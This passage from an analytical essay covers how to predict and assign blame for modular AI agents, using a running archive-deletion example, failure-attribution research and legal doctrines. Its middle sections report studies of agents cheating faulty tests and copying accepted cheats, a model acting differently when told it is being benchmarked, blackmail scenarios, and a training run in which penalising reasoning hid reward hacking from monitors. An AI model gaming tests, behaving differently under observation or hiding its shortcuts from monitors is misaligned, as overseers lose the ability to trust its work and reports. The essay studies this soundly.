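The shares add up to the full gain of 55 points, which is a useful property of the method. But the averaging hides that a strong executor adds 25 points with a strong planner and only 5 with a weak one, perhaps because it carries out bad plans as faithfully as good ones. This interaction is the gain from both upgrades together minus the gains from each alone, or 55 − 30 − 5 = 20 points. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two parts.

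A second agent might have success rates of 30%, 45%, 70% and 85%, in the same order. Its planner always adds 40 points and its executor always adds 15, so its Shapley shares are the same as the first agent's. But if the firm had to keep the weak planner, a better executor would raise the second agent's success rate by 15 points and the first agent's by only 5. The firm should therefore look at all four rates before spending any money.

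The same calculation for the real Gemini results gives the planner 21 points and the executor 14, with an interaction of 19. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the planner's share is 18 points and the executor's is minus 5, because using the larger model as the executor lowered success whichever model was the planner. Both DeepSeek shares are close to zero.

### Finding the mistake in one failed run

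Swap experiments test which components usually matter, but after a particular failure, a developer wants to know which one went wrong. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can identify that component from the record of the run.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest:

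```
Δ(i, t) = 1   if  Z(τ) = 1  and  Z(τ with i's action at step t corrected) = 0
(i*, t*)  =   the pair with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

Here τ is the run, i is a component, t is a step, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. The component i* is responsible for the failure, and t* is the decisive step. Choosing the earliest step that meets the condition is a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that several steps in one run may meet it, and that the visible symptom may come later than its cause.

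The definition also leaves some doubt about what happens after the correction. Suppose the planner chooses the wrong folder at step 2, and the executor separately mistypes a folder name at step 5. If we correct the planner and let the run continue, the executor may still make its mistake, in which case the planner's error is not decisive. But Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes the executor's typing, correcting the planner is enough to make the run succeed, and the failure is attributed to the planner alone.

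The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems, mostly on questions that require web research. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible component and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same answers. The best method for naming the component was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the step, and it was right in 14.2%. Giving a model the whole log at once worked better for naming the component, while showing it one step at a time worked better for finding the step. All the methods did badly on long logs. But in the one hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues examined this way, every method correctly identified the component most often at fault, so the verdicts may be more useful in aggregate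 than individually.

As *Who Broke the System?* (2026) explains, a language model in this role usually reads the log and estimates which correction would have reversed the failure, without running an experiment. The estimate is only as good as the log, and the Who&When logs contain each component's output but not all of its input. In the archive example, such a log would include the words "delete folder 7" but not the inventory that listed the folder as the only copy, so a reader could easily mistake the planner's error for bad luck.

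In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, includes the inputs and covers 220 failed runs from three systems, two that answer research questions and one that repairs software. Three experts first labelled the runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the component at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

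| What the language model could use | Right component | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full record, and the ability to replay steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, an old model, when it also had the correct answer or the software test results. Without those, its scores with the full record fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

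The score for components is also less impressive than it looks. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a component usually acts many times in a run, so a model can name the right component but the wrong step. When GPT-4o had the full record, this must have happened in more than half of the cases where it named the right component, so a developer who followed its advice would often fix the wrong thing in that component.

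Replaying a run comes closer to a real experiment. Chen and colleagues rerun the system to the suspected step, change that step's input to steer the component away from the error, and observe the next three steps. They stop there because chance differences build up over a long run and some systems would fail anyway. Their method can therefore show that a correction improves those three steps, but not that it would have made the task succeed.

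Later methods do better on the older dataset. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each suspect step would change the result. The method, which also uses the correct answer to the task, was tested with six language models. On average, it found the right step in 44.8% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 20.7% of the much longer runs from the hand-built one.

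### How the choice of rule changes the verdict

In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, the system had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, a component that searched the web returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. At step 9, another component passed them on unchecked. At step 12, a third made up a solution based on them, and the system gave the wrong answer.

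Wang and colleagues blame step 12. Under their rule, if no single correction would have rescued the run, the decisive error is the one whose correction would have reduced the failure most. They estimate that better definitions at step 8 would have helped but not been enough. Someone who thought complete definitions would have let the third component solve the problem would instead choose step 8, as the earliest decisive error.

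The method of measuring each correction also affects the result. It corrects the steps in the order they happened and credits each correction with the improvement it adds to the earlier ones. In the same way, upgrading the planner first in the invented example gives the planner 30 points and the executor 25. The executor's 25 points include all 20 points of interaction because it is upgraded second.

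Chen and colleagues use a different rule: the decisive step is the earliest one at which every feasible way of continuing would fail. If a later component has the job of catching an error and misses it, they hold that component responsible. For example, if one component invents a fact and a verifier approves it two steps later, they blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then.

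These rules can blame any of three parts for the deletion in the archive example.

| Rule | Version of the archive agent | Part responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | Any | Planner |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | The executor is ten lines of code that submit whatever they receive | Planner |
| Point at which failure becomes inevitable | The executor can refuse | Executor |
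| Missed check | The runtime has the job of protecting folders that have no copy | Runtime |

The rule about missed checks makes sense for someone repairing a system, since a verifier that approves invented facts needs attention whoever invented them. But whether a part should have caught an error depends on the job its designers gave it, while the other rules concern whether a correction would have caused a different outcome.

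Suppose the firm adds an instruction to the executor's prompt to check for another copy before deleting anything, and the executor ignores it. Every action in the run is the same as before and the folder is still lost, but the blame moves from the planner to the executor.

The choice of method also affects how often planners seem to be at fault. In TraceElephant, the components that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world account for about half or more of the failures, and planners and coordinators for 18% to 29%. This is compatible with the swap experiments, where the planner usually mattered more, because a component can make most of the mistakes and still be hard to improve on. If every available executor misreads one web page in five, swapping executors will make no difference, however many failures begin with a misread page.

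Planning mistakes may also be harder to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central coordinator, the language model found the decisive step in 52% of runs where that step came in the last third of the run, but in 8% where it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, often has no visible effect until much later. An engineer who relied on automatic fault-finding could therefore spend too much time repairing executors.

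### Causal contribution and intention

Even if everyone agreed on a rule, a part's causal contribution would not show that it intended anything. Suppose we add the power supply to the invented example as a third component. With the power off, the agent completes no tasks. The Shapley value averages what each component adds over all six orders of the three components, and it gives the power supply 54 of the 85 points, the planner 22 and the executor 9. The power supply makes the largest contribution, although nobody thinks it intends to save the firm money.

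The planner's output depends on the goal and the inventory, and different plans lead to different actions, whereas the power supply would deliver the same current whatever the firm wanted. A success rate doesn't show this difference, because it would fall if either component failed.

A part could also have an intention even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose the archive agent has two planners, both write "delete folder 7", and the runtime acts if either of them proposes a deletion. Removing one planner changes nothing, because the other still triggers the deletion. But if planners can have intentions, each of these intended the deletion as much as a single planner would have. The Shapley value handles this case better than removing one part at a time, because it divides the credit equally between the two planners, but it still measures only their effect on the outcome.

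A more basic limitation is that most of these experiments change a part's capability but not its goal. Replacing a good planner with a poor one makes the system miss its target more often but doesn't change the target. An engineer could test aims by keeping the same models and giving one part a different goal. The security tests in *PEAR* come close to this. Malicious instructions generally misled the system more often when planted with the planner than with the executor. This suggests that the system's behaviour follows the planner's instructions more closely than the executor's, but a system can follow an instruction once without being committed to it.

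To test for commitment, an engineer could combine the locked-folder case with a swap experiment. She would run each of two planners with each of two runtimes, one that calls the planner again after an error and one that stops, and record whether the agent looks for another way to save $3,000, whether or not it succeeds. If the agent keeps trying with one planner under both runtimes and gives up with the other under both, its persistence depends on the planner. If it keeps trying with both planners, but only under the runtime that calls them again, its persistence depends on the runtime. If it keeps trying with only one combination, its persistence depends on the planner and runtime together, and assigning each a share would hide that.

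## Do written plans, or tests of the parts, predict what the system will do?

Reading an agent's plan would be quicker than running experiments on its parts. If the intention to delete folder 7 is in the line the planner writes, anyone who reads that line should be able to predict the deletion.

Researchers have tested both whether agents do what their plans specify and whether changing a plan changes what they do. They test both because a plan might predict an act without causing it, or might affect what an agent does without accurately describing it, as a speed limit of 50 slows down drivers who still do 60.

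### Whether agents follow plans

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,120 runs of a coding agent that fixes software bugs. The agent's standing instructions normally include a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. The researchers removed this plan from some runs. In others, they dropped, added or reordered phases, or repeated the plan every five steps.

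The score for how closely a run followed its plan is the cube root of the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. These are the share of the plan's phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and a measure of how free the run is of other kinds of activity. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped half the plan, but it still scores 0.63 (the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1).

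GPT-5 mini usually skipped the planned step of reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the plan's order but added other activities. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training and repaired fewer bugs, and they did even worse with a poor plan. Removing a phase from the plan lowered performance even when the agent usually ignored that phase. So a plan can affect an agent's work without predicting the steps it takes.

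Engineers wrote that plan, so these results don't show whether an agent follows a plan it wrote itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the model wrote a plan for each task and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether each run included every step of the plan in order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three sets of tasks (household, shopping-style web and programming), only 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the task and model. On a fourth set, also of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed.

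On the household tasks, agents kept to longer plans less often: between 36% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, and between 5% and 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline was to be expected, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. The percentages are rough, because the program's agreement with human raters was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the humans agreed with each other no better.

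In another version, the runtime set the order of the steps, so the run had the planned structure by design. How well a plan predicts an agent's actions therefore depends heavily on the runtime. The archive agent's plan predicts its actions well because it has one step and the runtime sends it straight to the executor. Success is harder to predict from a plan. On the household tasks, a language model's ratings of the plans barely correlated with success (0.18 at most).

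It is also hard to tell whether a plan still affects a model many steps later. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays the same actions with and without the plan in the history and compares the model's internal activations. But the plan also makes the history longer, and the paper notes that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require filler text of the same length.

### Stated reasons and decisions

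Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an observer more evidence than a plan does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to test how well this text predicts behaviour. In some of the games, before acting, the model wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need to make a call worthwhile, the rule for comparing the two, and its decision.

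When a model stated its decision on a separate line, its action contradicted that line in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A cruder method, searching the free text for phrases like "should raise", gave a mismatch rate of 22% to 26%. Most of that was measurement error, because a model often mentions several options in its reasoning before choosing one.

The decisions followed less reliably from the reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. It wrote that the rule was to raise if its chance exceeded the chance it needed by more than five points, and then it called. About a third of its wrong decisions that Wang could classify broke with its reasoning in this way, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Almost all of Haiku's errors of this kind (99.5%) were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved these errors,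 from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8%. Haiku's tendency toward caution could have predicted these plays better than the rule it had just written.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning causes its decision is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model did either. Having the model rewrite its own sentences had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence it eliminated the behaviour. A handwritten sentence may be so unlike what the model would have written that the model corrects for it, so an edit that leaves the decision unchanged is only weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

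Sentences about self-preservation had little effect whichever method the researchers used. When a model wrote about its own survival and then blackmailed someone, self-preservation was probably not the motive, though a reader would naturally assume it was. The same caution applies to the motives that METR's analysts found in the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Some promises fail because the system has no means of keeping them, as Tang and colleagues found with reminders, but agents also break promises they could keep. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models pledged strong or absolute compliance in every run, then broke the pledge under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Predicting compliance was therefore usually right, but the pledge didn't improve the prediction, because the models had also pledged compliance in the runs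 where they didn't comply.

In one of the games in *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed cooperating in the next round and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either behavior happens, but the second suggests that some apparent bad faith is confusion about which option is which.

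### Google's training run

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

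During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

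If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number left unmentioned in the model's reasoning roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem was going away. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Even at the end, the reasoning included nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so it was still useful for catching them, but the absence of a mention had become much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

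Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing reasoning that carries more information about their output. This made the reasoning and output more consistent, including in models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. Finding one model's reasoning reliable therefore doesn't show that another model's is, or that the same model's will be after more training.

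### Planning that leaves no text

Language models do some planning that they don't write down. In the 2025 rhyming experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" that Claude had formed before writing the line. Claude then ended the line with "habit", so the representation helped determine what it wrote.

Choosing a rhyme several words ahead is much simpler than planning a week's work, but it means that part of a plan can be missing from every module's output. In the archive example, the planner might represent compression as a fallback while it writes "delete folder 7". The executor and anyone reading the log would see only those three words.

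Researchers can sometimes recover what the text omits. The interpretability company Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) can detect a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. This could help predict cheating that the model doesn't mention. The signal alone doesn't establish that models know they're cheating, as the title claims, because it might reflect only some feature of the work that tends to accompany cheating.

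### Parts that pass their tests

Instead of reading plans, an engineer could test each part alone and use the results to predict what the whole system will do. Suppose she separately asks the archive agent's planner and executor to permanently delete the only copy of some customer records, and both refuse. Both parts pass the test, but the system may still delete folder 7, because when they work together neither part receives both the fact that the deletion is permanent and the fact that the folder holds the only copy.

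*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much agents' behaviour changes when they can see one another's work, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

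In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests usually had the label "accepted". The results below are all for one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, with a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
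| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| The same, plus a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, and almost always rejected it | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why the sentence about acceptance made even lone agents cheat more. Or the record may show agents a method that passed when every honest solution had failed, which would help explain why they copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as a reason for copying, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can omit the real causes.

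Tests of single agents can still be useful. In several of the experiments, Vaid planted the record, so the agent reading it was responding to old submissions rather than to live teammates. These experiments tested only one part, but they revealed the tendency that the ordinary test of a lone agent had missed, because they gave the agent the kind of input it would receive in a team.

With the right measurements, the spread of cheating is fairly easy to predict. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated, mainly because their instructions included the sentence about acceptance. If they did so independently, the chance of at least one cheat is:

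```
team of 4:    1 − 0.67⁴   ≈  80%
team of 16:   1 − 0.67¹⁶  ≈  99.8%
```

Nearly every large team would then have an accepted cheat in its record, and almost every agent that read the record would copy the cheat. Even if each agent cheated at the lone agents' rate of 7%, a team of 16 would have a 69% chance of a first cheat. These estimates assume that agents working on the same problem behave independently, which may not be true, but they show how an act that is rare in one part can become common in the whole system.

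The tendency to cheat lasted mostly within a single conversation, and little of it passed through the written notes. When the same agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

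Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but every other model Vaid tested cheated much more after seeing a cheat accepted. Replacing one agent in a team could therefore change how the others behave, and testing the new agent by itself wouldn't reveal this.

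Agents may also behave differently because someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The study took a couple of days and covered a single environment, but it is a reason to make tests look as much like ordinary use as possible.

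### One act, several explanations

Even perfect knowledge of what an agent did leaves open what it believed and wanted. Suppose an agent has both facts about folder 7 in its input and deletes the folder whenever the saving exceeds the expected loss:

```
delete if   saving  >  p × L
```

Here p is the probability the agent assigns to losing the records for good, and L is the dollar cost it assigns to that loss. The saving is $3,200. Three very different agents would all delete the folder.

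| Agent | p | L | Now | After it accepts that the loss is certain | If deletion saved nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken | 1% | $100,000 | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Indifferent | 100% | $1,000 | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |
| Hostile | 100% | −$5,000 (it wants the records gone) | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

The deletion alone shows only that p × L is less than $3,200. Someone who knew what the agent believed could work out roughly how much it cared, and vice versa, but if both are unknown, any number of pairs will fit. The difference matters to the firm because better information would fix the first agent but not the other two.

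The last two columns show how experiments can narrow the choice, but each experiment relies on an assumption about the other unknown. For example, if the mistaken agent doesn't believe the message that the loss is certain, it will delete the folder again and look indifferent to the loss.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) find the same problem in research on deception. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

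In one of their AI examples, a model summarises loan applications and another copy of it decides on them from the summaries. Training rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The first model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or just a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries look the same either way.

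Language models add difficulties that dogs don't. When a model told to play a liar says something false, it may be deceiving someone or just following the instruction. A prompt meant to tempt a model into lying may instead change what it believes, making its false statement honest. Smith and colleagues conclude that attributing beliefs and goals to current models is difficult at best, and that in some cases there may be no determinate answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) avoids the problem by using "belief" and "commitment" only as labels for what it measures, and warns against treating them as evidence of intentionality.

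The choice between rival explanations of an agent's behavior matters for prediction only if they imply different behavior in some case the agent will meet. The three agents in the table would behave differently once deleting folders no longer saves anything, so a firm that has only watched the agent delete folders can't tell what it will do then.

### Choosing a way to predict

An observer can predict what a modular agent will do from its plan, from its parts, or by taking the intentional stance towards the whole. Each method requires different knowledge and fails in different circumstances.

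| Basis of the prediction | What the observer has to know | Works best when | Tends to fail when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The written plan | The text, and what the runtime does with it | The plan is short and the runtime enforces it | The executor can depart from the plan, or circumstances change |
| The parts | How each part responds to the inputs it will really receive | There are few handovers and the engineer can reproduce them | Parts produce inputs for one another that nobody tested |
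| The whole, as a rational agent | Its goal, and which information can affect its decisions | The system keeps finding new routes to the same goal | Information stays divided, or the runtime ends the pursuit |

In the archive example, the plan correctly predicts the deletion. Tests of the parts also predict it, if the engineer gives the planner the real inventory and then gives the executor the planner's line and the notice. As before, the intentional stance gives the wrong prediction if she assumes that the system has combined the two facts and cares about the records.

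If another program has locked folder 7, the plan predicts only the first attempt. Tests of the parts can predict what follows only if they included the error message and the engineer knows whether the runtime calls the planner again. If the system has repeatedly found other ways to save money, the intentional stance is the simplest way to predict that the bill will come down, though it doesn't predict which folder the agent will choose.

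Predicting the outcome of a task, rather than each step, has a greater advantage when the task is longer. An engineer who predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 36% chance of getting twenty steps in a row right. She may still predict the outcome correctly, just as a beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

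The same method would have had mixed success with Vaid's agents. An observer who assumed that the agents wanted their code accepted would correctly predict that most of them would copy an accepted cheat. But the observer would wrongly predict the same of Claude Opus 5.5, and would have no reason to expect agents in the large networks to stop cheating on the second problem. To predict these behaviors, the observer would need to know which model was running and what input it had.

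## Who is responsible when the parts act together?

We can predict that the archive agent will delete folder 7 without knowing who is responsible for the lost records. Each part of the agent helps cause the loss, but so does the power supply, which nobody would blame. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes causal responsibility, which belongs to anything whose action brought about a result, from moral responsibility, which also requires control over the choice between options.

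In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can do things for which nobody is morally responsible. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know how it will behave and can control it. When a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker can't fully predict it and its operator can't fully control it. It would be unfair to blame either for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and the machine itself isn't a suitable target for blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

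The archive example seems to fit, because the manager who set the 30% target didn't know folder 7 existed, and the company that trained the planner had never heard of the manager.

A common reply is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. A dog owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but she can still be at fault for leaving the gate open. Similarly, a firm that lets an agent delete folders can foresee that the agent may delete the wrong one.

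This reply works when someone was careless. If everybody took every reasonable precaution and the records still vanished, nobody would be to blame, just as nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a warehouse. A defender of a responsibility gap could say that the cases feel different because the agent, unlike lightning, chose the folder. Danaher (2016) uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. That may be a real social problem, but it doesn't show that anyone has escaped blame they deserved.

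Learning also explains less of the archive disaster than one might expect. The runtime is ordinary software, so its engineers could have worked out beforehand which part would receive the inventory and which would receive the deletion notice. They couldn't have predicted the planner's exact output, but they had enough control to send both messages to the same part.

The example is hard because so many people are involved. One company may have trained the planner, another the executor, and a third may have written the runtime, while the firm set the target and granted the permissions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. It differs from Matthias's gap because each of these people did control something and so bears some of the blame, though their share may be small.

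### Whether the model could bear the blame

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a language model can't be morally responsible. If it could, there would be no gap in responsibility to fill. On this account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action, recognise the action as its own, and answer for it. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

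Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. A model samples each word fragment partly at random, and a random pick is no more a choice than a coin toss. In Keshet's view, models that reason at length only generate more text the same way and select among the results.

Keshet is right about randomness, though few people who attribute choices to models rely on it. The rest of the argument is more doubtful. Keshet writes that developers don't use sampling during training, so a model learns only to continue human text. But developers now also train models by reinforcement, having them generate their own answers and rewarding the good ones. A model trained this way learns something about which answers work, in addition to what people write. Keshet could reply that it still means nothing to the model whether its answer works. That reply repeats Searle's Chinese room argument without adding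 a reason to accept it.

The condition about answering for an action is harder for the archive agent to meet. Suppose the firm asks the planner the next day why it proposed deleting folder 7. The runtime includes the log in a new call, and the model writes a sensible explanation. A person can usually answer for what she did without first reading a record of it, but the model relies on the log, and it would explain another company's log in much the same way.

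Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This doesn't yet answer Matthias, who argued that those people lack the control that responsibility requires. Anyone who accepts both arguments is left with a responsibility gap, because neither the machine nor the people can be held responsible.

### Whether calling it an agent shifts the blame

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that a model has more or less of. They warn that companies gain from persuading the public that their products are agents, because blame for a harmful act can then shift from the company to an opaque neural network.

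The warning is especially relevant to modular agents, because each named part gives people something else to blame. A firm can say "the planner decided to delete it" without mentioning its own role or its permission settings.

However, calling something an agent doesn't necessarily excuse anyone. A delivery driver is clearly an agent, but if the driver negligently hits a parked car on the job, the employer usually still has to pay. Whether agency shifts blame depends on the rules connecting the agent to whoever put it to work.

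The claim that agency is only a status also goes too far. Whether the archive agent will look for other savings after finding folder 7 locked doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. But Timaite and Castelle could grant this and keep their main point, since we can't tell from a system's persistence whom to hold accountable for what it does.

### An unknowing instrument

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm through somebody else. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the killing did not happen as she had planned. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone with a guilty mind who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime counts as having committed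 it.

Suppose a manager at the archive firm wants the customer records gone before a lawsuit. She works out that a 30% target will lead the planner to folder 7, so she sets that target. She has destroyed the records just as if she had deleted them herself, however many parts lie between her and the folder. A court probably wouldn't need the doctrine, which concerns innocent people, because it could treat the agent as a tool, like a shredder.

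In the original example, nobody wanted the records destroyed, so nobody had the guilty mind the doctrine requires. The planner can't fill that position either, because it and the executor are both software, and a court has no person to convict in either role. If they were two employees, and the planner knew both facts and hid them from the executor, the planner would be in the mother's position and the executor in the nurse's. If the executor had also known both facts and gone ahead, the executor would no longer be innocent, and both employees could be guilty.

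A prosecutor could still charge a manager with a crime that requires only recklessness, if one covers the loss. The prosecutor would have to show that the manager knew the agent might destroy irreplaceable records and unreasonably took that risk.

### Adding up what the parts know

Courts have had to decide what a company knows when no single part of it has all the facts, as with the archive agent. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several cheques for smaller amounts. Federal law required the bank to report withdrawals of that size, but it hadn't.

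The trial judge told the jury to add up what the bank's employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another, and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

Critics think this lets a court attribute a guilty mind to a company by adding together what innocent employees knew. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein (1997) argued that wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding an awkward fact, explains the leading cases better. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court rejected a similar jury instruction because it would let a jury find that a company had knowingly committed fraud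 by combining what was known by employees who had never been in contact.

If the planner and executor were two clerks at a firm, one would have read that folder 7 is the only copy and the other that deletion is permanent. Under the Bank of New England instruction, the firm would have known it was destroying the only copy for good. Under the critics' approach, it would have known this only if someone had avoided putting the two facts together. The critics' approach is closer to the stricter rule about what a system knows, and that rule better predicted the archive agent's behaviour.

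But assigning liability is different from predicting behaviour. A rule that treats divided knowledge as ignorance gives firms a reason to keep knowledge divided, which takes only one line of code in a modular agent's runtime. An engineer who withholds deletion notices from the planner to save tokens has made a design mistake, but withholding them because the planner kept flagging deletions as problems looks like wilful blindness, even though the two runtimes would be identical.

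The doctrine adds up only what employees know, and software isn't an employee. A court might extend the doctrine and decide that the firm knew what was in its agent's prompts. But even the Bank of New England court treated wilfulness as a separate question from knowledge. The jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, but not simply by adding up what each employee knew.

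### When a program makes the deal

Courts have also had to decide whose state of mind counts when computer programs trade without human involvement. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered 15 such trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. A fault had cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed its software to fall back on a price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate, when market data was missing. The exchange's software then closed other traders' positions at that price.

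B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other traders had made a mistake and B2C2 knew about it. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened.

The majority asked what the programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and whether he had expected the fallback price to be accepted only by someone making a mistake. They found that he hadn't, so Quoine had broken its contract. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a mistake.

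The majority's approach works for the ten-line executor. Its programmer meant it to submit whatever it received, and it did. The approach works much less well for the planner. The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Asking about its programmer made sense because he had typed in the number 10. Even if an engineer made a language model nearly deterministic by turning off the randomness in its sampling, nobody would have decided that it should write "delete folder 7".

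Lord Mance's question is easier to apply here. Any archivist who saw both facts about folder 7 would have stopped the deletion at once, and a court can conclude this without finding the relevant state of mind in the planner, the executor or their programmers. His approach causes a problem in trading, where people need to know that a bargain will stand even if it later looks absurd, but deleting records creates no similar bargain to protect.

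### Rules that don't need a machine's intention

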